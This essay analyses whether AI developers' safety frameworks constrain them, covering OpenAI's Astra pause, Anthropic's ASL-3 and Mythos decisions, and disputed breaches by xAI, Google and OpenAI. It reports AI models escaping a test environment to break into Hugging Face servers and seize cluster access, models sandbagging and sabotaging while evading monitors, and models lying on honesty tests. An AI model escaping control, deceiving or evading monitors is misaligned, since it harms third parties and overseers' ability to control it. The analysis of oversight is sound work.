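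The companies scored worst on their promise to protect model weights. They averaged 17% on the three questions about it, and 11 of the 16, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public documentation, not that the company leaves its weights unguarded. Firms have good reasons to keep quiet about security, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. That promise was a poor fit for some of the companies, which hardly develop models of their own. Scores can also be too high. One of the questions is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and a company could earn that point with a blog post about those teams even if its managers routinely ignore them.

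Even OpenAI's 83% in the study does not show that its promises to the White House constrained it. The company may have earned much of that score by doing things it would have done anyway, such as testing its models before release. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within about six months on what they did to keep each promise, partly to clarify whether they acted differently because of it.

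### Why developers want room for judgement

The best argument for discretion is that precise rules depend on precise tests, and the tests have repeatedly turned out to be wrong. OpenAI's original 2023 rule was much firmer: it could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Staff measured this by re-running the capability tests on the model with its safeguards on. But a model that refuses test questions scores low even if a determined attacker could get past the refusals. The rule was easy to check, but a company could have followed it exactly and still released a dangerous model. In the 2025 rewrite, OpenAI called the method "flawed" and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard.

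Anthropic had a similar experience with its first policy, which called for tests with a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of the model. After a year, Anthropic reported that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence. The policy also called for evaluations every three months. Staff once breached this rule by finishing three days late because they were improving the tests, and the delay was probably good for safety. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance.

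Fixed rules can also miss unforeseen dangers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's most urgent problem was models escaping from its research systems, and it decided it needed an approach that "extends beyond" its existing framework. If it had treated the framework as a complete list of its duties, it would have done less. In April 2026, Anthropic similarly clarified that it remains free to pause development even when its policy does not require it to.

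These examples justify some kinds of discretion better than others. A company could set its rules as a minimum, leaving its leaders free to be stricter but not more lenient. When a test turns out to be flawed, the company could keep the old rule in force until an outside reviewer has agreed to a replacement, although this would be slow and would sometimes delay a model for no good reason.

Immature science justifies vague thresholds much better than vague procedures. Nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability that a model will help someone start a pandemic, but companies in other industries have long known how to appoint a risk officer, bring in auditors and record who overruled whom. The SaferAI scores are consistent with this. The gap between the median developer and the best existing practice is largest in governance and smallest in risk analysis, where even the composite of best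 practices reaches only 39%. The researchers suggest that governance can borrow from established precedents, while risk analysis may have to wait for new methods. If so, developers could give up much of their discretion over procedure without waiting for better tests.

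## When a threshold was reached and the company slowed down

In August 2026, OpenAI's staff decided that they could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra, which brought stricter rules into force. They could have rated the model High, and outsiders would have struggled to prove them wrong. OpenAI presents the slowdown that summer as evidence that it paces its own development. But its models had broken into another company's systems a few weeks earlier, which gave OpenAI plenty of reason to slow down whatever its framework required.

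### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The test environment should have had no open internet access, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards so that staff could see the models' full abilities. The models escaped and, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, mostly while looking for answers to the test. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. In its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) also reported that the models had entered four accounts on other services.

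A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and Astra was not involved. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July. Its staff had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board. After an outage in early July, the company repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use them during these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

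The first slowdown was immediate. OpenAI said in August that it had paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and had then decided case by case which could resume. It briefed its board's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls, which it said came "at the cost of research velocity". OpenAI had not yet found that any model might be Critical, so the framework's rule about halting development doesn't explain the pause.

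### From the Critical finding to the release

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused all internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, while some training and testing that met them continued. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release.

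On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company said its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. If the monitors raise a top-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

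OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but held back some smaller experiments. On 1 September, it formally rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient. The release began two days later. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and, within days, to paying users, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The launch version reviewed and patched code but refused more advanced tasks, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack, as Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitored all outside use of Astra with tools and warned customers that the monitor would sometimes stop legitimate work.

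One of these safeguards had a weakness that OpenAI acknowledged on release day: Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When staff instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI weighed this against other tests, in which Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). This finding casts doubt on OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model so far, but it does not establish that the safeguards failed in public use, and Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation.

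### Did the incident or the framework cause the slowdown?

OpenAI's explanations varied. On 18 August it gave both the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down, but told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September it said it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to harden its training infrastructure.

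Judging by the dates, the incident is a more likely cause of the two-week pause than the framework. OpenAI gave no start date, but if two full weeks had passed by 18 August, the pause began no later than 4 August. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, after evaluations over the previous few days. At a security conference that week, an OpenAI employee said the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios. The framework may still have contributed, because it also requires safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, and staff may have expected Astra's results.

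The framework has a better claim to some of the other steps.

| Step | Reason OpenAI gave | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, July | The incident | No pause |
| Pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks | Both in August, the incident in September | A halt only for a Critical model without a specified standard of protection |
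| Pausing Astra work that fell short on security, from 7 August | Possible Critical rating | A halt until OpenAI specified a Critical standard |
| Holding the largest run until 28 August | Both | Safeguards during the development of a Critical model |
| Limiting advanced cyber work at launch | Critical rating | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

The best evidence that the threshold mattered is that OpenAI treated Astra differently from Sol. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI required every model at least as capable as Sol to be monitored during reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools. Once it found that Astra might meet the Critical threshold, it extended monitoring to all other use of Astra with tools. The GPT-6 Astra system card also describes strict controls after the incident and further ones after the finding. The incident alone can't explain why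 OpenAI added controls for one model and not the other. OpenAI might have watched a more dangerous model more closely without any framework, but the framework gave staff an agreed point at which to demand closer monitoring. OpenAI had also strengthened its safeguards in June 2025, more than a year before the incident, when its models were nearing the High threshold in biology.

Publicity and politics are harder to rule out as reasons for the slowdown. On the day of the Astra announcement, Fortune published Forlini (2026), *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reported that members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. The Trump administration was also working out how to evaluate models before release. Restraint therefore helped OpenAI's reputation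 more that month than it would have when AI was getting less attention.

The slowdown was costly, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how costly, because the company referred to "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The delay to Astra probably cost more. But the length of that delay is unclear, because OpenAI had announced no release date and would have needed some of the 27 days between the 7 August announcement and the release for ordinary testing.

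The case does worst on the fourth test, whether OpenAI could easily have reinterpreted the rule. Astra reached the Critical level before OpenAI had written a standard for that level, a gap that ailabwatch had pointed out in April 2025. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had written one. OpenAI could answer that its announcement of 7 August specified the new controls, or that "cannot rule out" is weaker than a formal rating. The formal rating came on the same day as the judgement that the safeguards were sufficient, so by the second argument OpenAI never had a model rated Critical without sufficient safeguards. The text allows both the strict reading and the looser one, so the rule alone could not have forced a full halt.

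Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocates who track OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, credits the company with pausing some Astra work but says its safeguards were "being improvised at the moment of need". It also argues that a framework that a company updates only in response to a serious incident is not serving its purpose. If OpenAI had written a standard in April 2025, it would have done so before it knew which product it would delay. Instead, it had to decide in August 2026 how much protection was enough while its most valuable model was on hold. Improvised safeguards can still be good, though, and a standard written in April 2025 might have missed much of what OpenAI learned from Hugging Face.

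OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework since. In a November post about how it manages risk, it described new requirements, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use).

The framework probably affected how OpenAI protected Astra and what customers could do with it at launch. The incident is the better explanation for the training pause. The framework's effect on the release date is unclear, because OpenAI needed time both to repair its research systems and to protect Astra.

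OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra although no published threshold clearly required it, which makes the framework look less decisive. Jackson reports that the model, due in October, was more prone to deception than its predecessors, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also points to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which counts against the suspicion that the decision was a publicity stunt. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but thinks leaving such decisions to any private company is negligent.

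### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's announcement stated that the company had not determined that Opus 4 could do this. However, the company could no longer rule it out, as it had done for every earlier model.

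One reason was a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card for Opus 4, participants who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The trial was small, and having a good plan is still far from having a working weapon. But Anthropic's policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was below it.

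Anthropic put more than 100 security controls in place to make the model's weights harder to steal, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that stored the weights. Such large files would then take longer to copy, giving the security team more time to notice a theft. To prevent misuse, the company also ran classifiers that blocked a narrow range of questions and answers about weapons.

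Anthropic didn't publish a total cost. In research from earlier that year, a version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run a model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, or about four in every thousand. The version on Opus 4 may have needed more or less computing power, but if the figure was similar, Anthropic was using about as much to filter a product as OpenAI later used to monitor its research. Most users would have noticed no difference, and those most likely to notice one were biologists and chemists whose legitimate questions resembled dangerous ones.

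The case for constraint is stronger here than with Astra. Anthropic had published both the threshold and the required protections months before it trained a model that might need them. California had not yet passed SB 53, and no scandal was pushing the company to act. Anthropic applied the new protections only to the model it could not clear, as its policy required, and released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under the older ASL-2 protections. A company that only wanted to look careful could have announced the new protections for both.

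Commercial interest explains some of this. Anthropic sells to businesses that value a reputation for safety, and an attack planned with Claude's help could ruin the company, so it would probably have had a weapons filter even without a policy. But commercial interest less easily explains why the company had such demanding protections ready by the time it released Opus 4. Anthropic has since said that the ASL-3 standard pushed it to develop better classifiers. That is the company's own account, but the plans it published in October 2024 support it, because they show staff building towards the standard seven months before the release.

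Anthropic could still change the rule, and it had narrowed the standard's security requirements only days before launching Opus 4. The policy seems to have changed the model's safeguards and the work staff did before the launch, but there is no public sign that it delayed the release.

Anthropic could also afford the ASL-3 safeguards, whereas it expected those for higher levels to be very expensive. The Opus 4 case is good evidence that a framework can lead a company to build costly but manageable safeguards on time, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic would have stopped work if it had been unable to build them.

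### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview far more tightly than Opus 4, though apparently no rule required it to. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 as part of Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity initiative, and gave access to launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations. A safer version followed in June, and Anthropic's head of product management told Axios the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

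Anthropic was worried about the model's skill at cyberattacks, but none of the capability thresholds in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy covered them, so the restriction fails the test of whether the policy called for it in advance. It passes the test of cost, because Anthropic kept its best model from most of its customers. But the restriction also had commercial advantages, since a scarce model attracts attention and some of the world's largest companies got to use it first.

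OpenAI had a cyber threshold, and it began a broad release of Astra within four weeks of finding that the model might have crossed it. Anthropic had no such threshold but kept Mythos from the general public for about two months. The comparison is rough, because the models and their safeguards differed, and by September defenders had had months to prepare for attacks by AI. It is still a reason to doubt that a framework's wording determines how cautious a release will be.

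The policy did require Anthropic to publish something about Mythos, and a critic on the forum LessWrong argued that the company did so too late. Smith's AI-generated article *Anthropic May Have Violated Its Own RSP* summarises the complaint. Under version 3.0, when Anthropic "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how the new model affected the report's analysis. Anthropic acknowledged on 7 April that Mythos was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, which the latest report covered, and it published a system card and a risk update for Mythos. But many launch partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

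The critic argues that the two groups of users were too similar for the rule to cover only one of them. If giving the model to 40 more organisations in April was a public deployment, then giving it to some of the largest technology and finance companies in March must have been one too. Anthropic could answer that a limited research programme is not public in any ordinary sense. It could also say that the April release was not public either, in which case it published its analysis before the rule required it.

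Anthropic's reading seems at least as natural as the critic's, so the case for a breach is weak. The complaint is stronger if the rule is meant to let outsiders judge a model's risks once it leaves the company, because they got the analysis several weeks late. The critic accepts that the delay probably made little difference to the risk of catastrophe, and is more worried that a company developing dangerous technology might be unable to follow its own checklist.

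A separate rule requires Anthropic to publish the same kind of discussion for powerful models it uses internally, within 30 days of determining that a model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic decides when to make that determination, and therefore when the 30 days begin. The critic found it unclear whether Anthropic had made it for Mythos before April.

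## Disputed and admitted breaches

The complaint about Mythos Preview depended on what counts as a public deployment, and most accusations that a developer broke its own safety framework involve a similar dispute over wording. The conduct behind them varies. A company may skip a step its rules require, take it late, or read the rules narrowly and conclude that they don't require it. Sometimes a company reports its own lapse, which is evidence of both its honesty and its failure to comply.

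Several of the accusations come from the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks AI companies' safety policies and publicises what it considers violations. It doesn't count how often companies follow their rules, so its findings can't be used to estimate how common breaches are. Its main factual claims about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex match OpenAI's own documents, but the figures and company replies in the disputes with Google and xAI come from the group's account.

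### The Deployment Safety Board

Before OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework, its internal Deployment Safety Board was responsible for reviewing new models before they reached users. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed the model. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, this deployment was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to briefly dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

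This was a clear breach because the test came first, and no later review could have protected the people in it. It is less clear who was to blame, since Microsoft ran Bing and OpenAI's leaders may not have chosen the timing. But a review requirement does little if the developer's main commercial partner can go ahead without a review.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Sam Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go through the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Murati made sure that the model was reviewed anyway.

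Altman answered the wider attack on his credibility in general terms. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him telling the court that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Murati has since founded a rival company, which gives her a reason to criticise him. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she wanted him to stay on as chief executive in 2023, so a simple grudge doesn't explain her testimony very well.

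OpenAI did not breach the rule in this case, because the review took place. If Murati's account is right, it took place because she, as an executive, was senior enough to question what the chief executive had told her, whereas a junior employee might have taken his word for it. Her testimony is not evidence that the review changed the model or its release.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, Musk's AI company, was late with its whole framework. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives the Midas Project's account: xAI published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline it had accepted at the Seoul summit.

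The August version of xAI's framework contained a numerical limit, which few frameworks have. It ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the benchmark.

xAI's justification was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent. xAI has a point, because a programming tool seldom faces the kind of question that MASK asks. But programmers also depend on a coding agent to tell them truthfully whether its code works. And xAI could have exempted coding models when it wrote the rule, at a time when a model it released a week later must have been nearly ready.

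The limit evidently did not constrain this release, and if the Midas Project has described the rule accurately, this is the clearest breach of a published framework among the recent disputes. Readers can check it by comparing two numbers, and xAI's defence depends on an exception that the rule, as described, did not contain.

The limit may have affected a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but presumably means the rate of lying, since the article places it just below the limit.) xAI may have made the model more honest to comply, or tuned it to the test, or the score may have been one point under the limit by luck.

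### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. In one, a set of attacks on simulated networks, the model succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out.

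A model rated High in cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful action by the model itself, before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI did not claim to have met that standard. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but the monitors checked activity only after it had happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

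OpenAI's defence was that its framework did not require these safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. In a note in the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking both its framework and SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company said the model had completed the full testing and governance process, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding on autonomy. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said that the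 rule did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, also finds the wording unambiguous, and reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, looked into the company's explanations and found them unconvincing.

The critics' reading fits the text better, because autonomy is mentioned only in the description of the risk and not in the requirement itself. OpenAI can reasonably answer that a safeguard is meant to address the risk listed beside it, and that a model that cannot act alone for long poses less of that risk.

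Another part of OpenAI's framework is harder to reconcile with this answer. It lists arguments the company could use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough, and one is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI would hardly need that argument if the requirement never applied to such models. The more natural reading is that a lack of autonomy can satisfy the requirement, but OpenAI has to argue this in a Safeguards Report and support it with evidence.

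The framework's entry on long-range autonomy is less helpful. It lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response if a model is High in any tracked area, which could mean every High model or only one that is also autonomous. In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, ailabwatch wrote that the framework "probably" required misalignment safeguards for models rated High in cybersecurity. So the critics did not invent their reading to attack this release, though at least one careful reader was already unsure of it.

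Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it had no robust test for that. It relied on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench, which measures how well a model completes tasks on a computer's command line. The evidence in the system card is mixed:

- OpenAI wrote that the model's progress through multi-step attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
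- CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, saw the model reach new results after tens of hours of work.
- Irregular, a security company, found that the model often asked for hints or gave up, and that it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks.
- Apollo Research found strong sabotage abilities, which it said may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model is unable to do. Its tasks were short, however, and it had told the model to commit sabotage.

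OpenAI's main argument was the kind Apollo had warned about. The company also assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no good way to rule that out either. Thezvi argues that the same precaution should apply to both. The framework does not explicitly require that precaution for autonomy, but OpenAI gave no convincing reason for the difference.

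OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex was probably a breach. The case is weaker than the one against xAI, because it depends on how several passages fit together, and nobody has shown that the missing safeguards led to any harm. OpenAI also published most of the facts that its critics used. As thezvi points out, penalising the company would mean penalising it for making a good commitment and being open about not meeting it.

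The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*, Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that the responsible model clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could no longer rely on its earlier defence, because the models had reportedly worked independently for days. It could still argue that the rule covers large-scale internal deployment, whereas the models had escaped during a test. In August, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the main reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It may therefore have followed the letter of the rule but left a monitoring gap where the incident happened. By November, OpenAI was monitoring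 all internal deployments that use tools.

Johnston and Calvin also argued in July that the models appeared to have reached the Critical threshold, which would have obliged OpenAI to halt their development. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this but promised a technical report. Johnston accepted that the wording was open to dispute, because one definition of Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have qualified. The other definition, a new kind of attack on a hardened target, does not include that phrase, but outsiders would have had to establish that the strategy was new and the target hardened. This accusation is therefore much less certain than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex.

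### Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. According to Gallagher, the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

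The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations for Deep Think. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson said Google had also run additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google published Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (Google's equivalent of a system card). Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start.

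That is plausible, but the timing alone does not prove it. The comparison of scores is also weaker than it looks, because a special reasoning mode can beat the standard model partly by spending longer on each problem. An earlier version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison. Still, the rule covers material increases in performance as well as new capabilities, and Google could not avoid it just by showing that the underlying model was the same.

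Google's second answer matters more because the commitment, as Gallagher quotes it, requires Google to evaluate its models but not to publish the results. If Google ran suitable tests before the launch, it kept that promise, although the public could not check. Thezvi calls the release without any safety discussion "rather unacceptable", which is a fair criticism of Google's openness but does not show that it skipped the tests. The public evidence for a breach is weak, and Google could probably settle the matter by publishing the dates and results of the additional evaluations.

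### The lapses Anthropic reported

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four ways it had fallen short of the policy's full requirements.

| Subject | Lapse | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Staff finished the latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit | Extended the interval to six months and defined it more clearly |
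| Autonomy tests | Staff replaced the placeholder tasks named in the policy without amending the policy | Removed the ambiguity about whether this needed an amendment |
| Elicitation, or getting a model to show its full ability | Some tests left out basic techniques | Began tracking such gaps systematically |
| Safety margin | Staff had not designed the tests in one area to establish the required sixfold margin | Noted the limits of current methods in the new policy |

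Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is plausible for the delay and for the new autonomy tasks, which Anthropic considered better than the old ones. Weak elicitation could be more serious, because it can make a dangerous model look safe. One of the missing techniques was best-of-N, in which testers let a model try a task several times and keep its best attempt. If a model solves a task on 10% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A tester who allows only one attempt could therefore miss that an attacker who makes ten would usually succeed. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities, and its internal Capability Report had disclosed the gaps.

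These were real breaches, though mostly small ones. Anthropic admitted them on the day it replaced the policy, when it no longer had to meet the old requirements, so admitting them did it little harm. But outsiders would have found it very hard to discover the elicitation gaps themselves. Anthropic also counted its change of autonomy tasks as a lapse, although the rule was ambiguous and only one reading required it to amend the policy first. OpenAI, by contrast, resolved its own ambiguity in favour of the release.

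An annual review of this kind depends on staff noticing problems and reporting them. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its internal channels for reporting violations and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. OpenAI also lets any employee raise concerns about breaches of its framework and promises to investigate them. At both companies, an employee can start an inquiry even if no outsider knows of a problem.

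### Why nobody can settle a dispute before release

Outsiders usually learn the relevant facts too late to affect the decision. OpenAI published its reading of the misalignment rule on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Customers already had the model when Fortune reported the Midas Project's accusation five days later. The rule also covered use inside OpenAI, which had begun before the release, when the team behind the model used early versions to debug its training.

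At OpenAI, the same people interpret the rules and apply them. When critics questioned the company's finding on autonomy, it cited the judgement of its own Safety Advisory Group. Gallagher notes that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model is released. California can act under SB 53 after a violation, but the attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

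Lack of access is only part of the problem. Apollo, Irregular, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute all tested the capabilities or safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex, or a near-final version of it, for OpenAI's system card. None of them had the job of deciding what the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI could have put that question to one of them, or to an outside lawyer, without giving many more people access to the model.

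Such a referee could not have established whether the model had long-range autonomy, because nobody had a good test for it, but could have decided what OpenAI had to do while that was unknown. A referee would also need some freedom to excuse minor breaches, since it would be absurd to block a model because staff had spent three extra days improving its tests. Those judgements would then be made by someone who was not trying to ship the model.

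OpenAI noticed the ambiguity before the launch, early enough to write a note about it in the system card. On its own, it could have taken the simpler step of publishing that note a few weeks before the release, or as soon as it found the problem. Calvin and the Midas Project could then have objected while OpenAI still had time to add the safeguards or amend the rule.

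## Amending the commitments

A developer that finds one of its rules inconvenient can change the rule instead of breaking it or arguing about its meaning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reached its ninth version in July 2026. Under that version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

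A promise like this can still constrain the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that they never needed to be ironclad, because a company will work hard to avoid falling embarrassingly short of its own standard. His best example is the filters Anthropic built for ASL-3. Researchers had to develop them, engineers to run them cheaply, and other staff to handle complaints and requests for exemptions. Many of these people had other priorities, and Karnofsky believes the filters would have ended up much weaker without the policy. When someone proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next published report.

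Karnofsky helped create the policy he is judging, but he also criticizes it. He worries that its focus on protecting model weights drew effort away from routine security work. His account suggests that rules a developer can rewrite work as long as following them is easier than rewriting them. Following them was easier for the ASL-3 filters but not for the protections Anthropic had planned for more dangerous models, and Anthropic rewrote the policy before it needed those protections.

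### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

Some amendments correct a rule that works poorly. Anthropic's 2024 switch to less frequent testing was mostly a correction of this kind. Other amendments weaken a rule, and these are most suspect when the rule is about to apply, because the company then knows which product the rule would delay.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing model weights. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders not working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak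 was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights.

That reasoning is plausible, but it would have been just as plausible months earlier. Karnofsky gives a likelier explanation for the timing, which is that staff disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to protect against even skilled technical employees with authorised access, which he thinks would have been unrealistic in the time available. If that reading was correct, Anthropic removed a requirement that it was about to miss. The public probably lost little protection, but this is the clearest case in the policy's history of Anthropic weakening a rule just before it applied.

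Anthropic had dropped another promise seven weeks before the release. In its 2023 policy, it had committed to defining ASL-4, the next set of protections, by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs.

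The policy's changelog dates the decision to March 2025. Anthropic explained there that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, so defining each level's tests in advance would add needless complexity. Even if that is right, keeping the promise would have been useful, because staff would have had to work out what ASL-4 demanded before May 2025 and might have found then that the company could not meet it. Anthropic publicly acknowledged that difficulty nine months later.

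### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such commitment.

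| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Implied promise to pause | No promise to pause |
| Protecting weights from states | Required at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's work | Anthropic had to make a case that it had contained the risk | Threshold removed |
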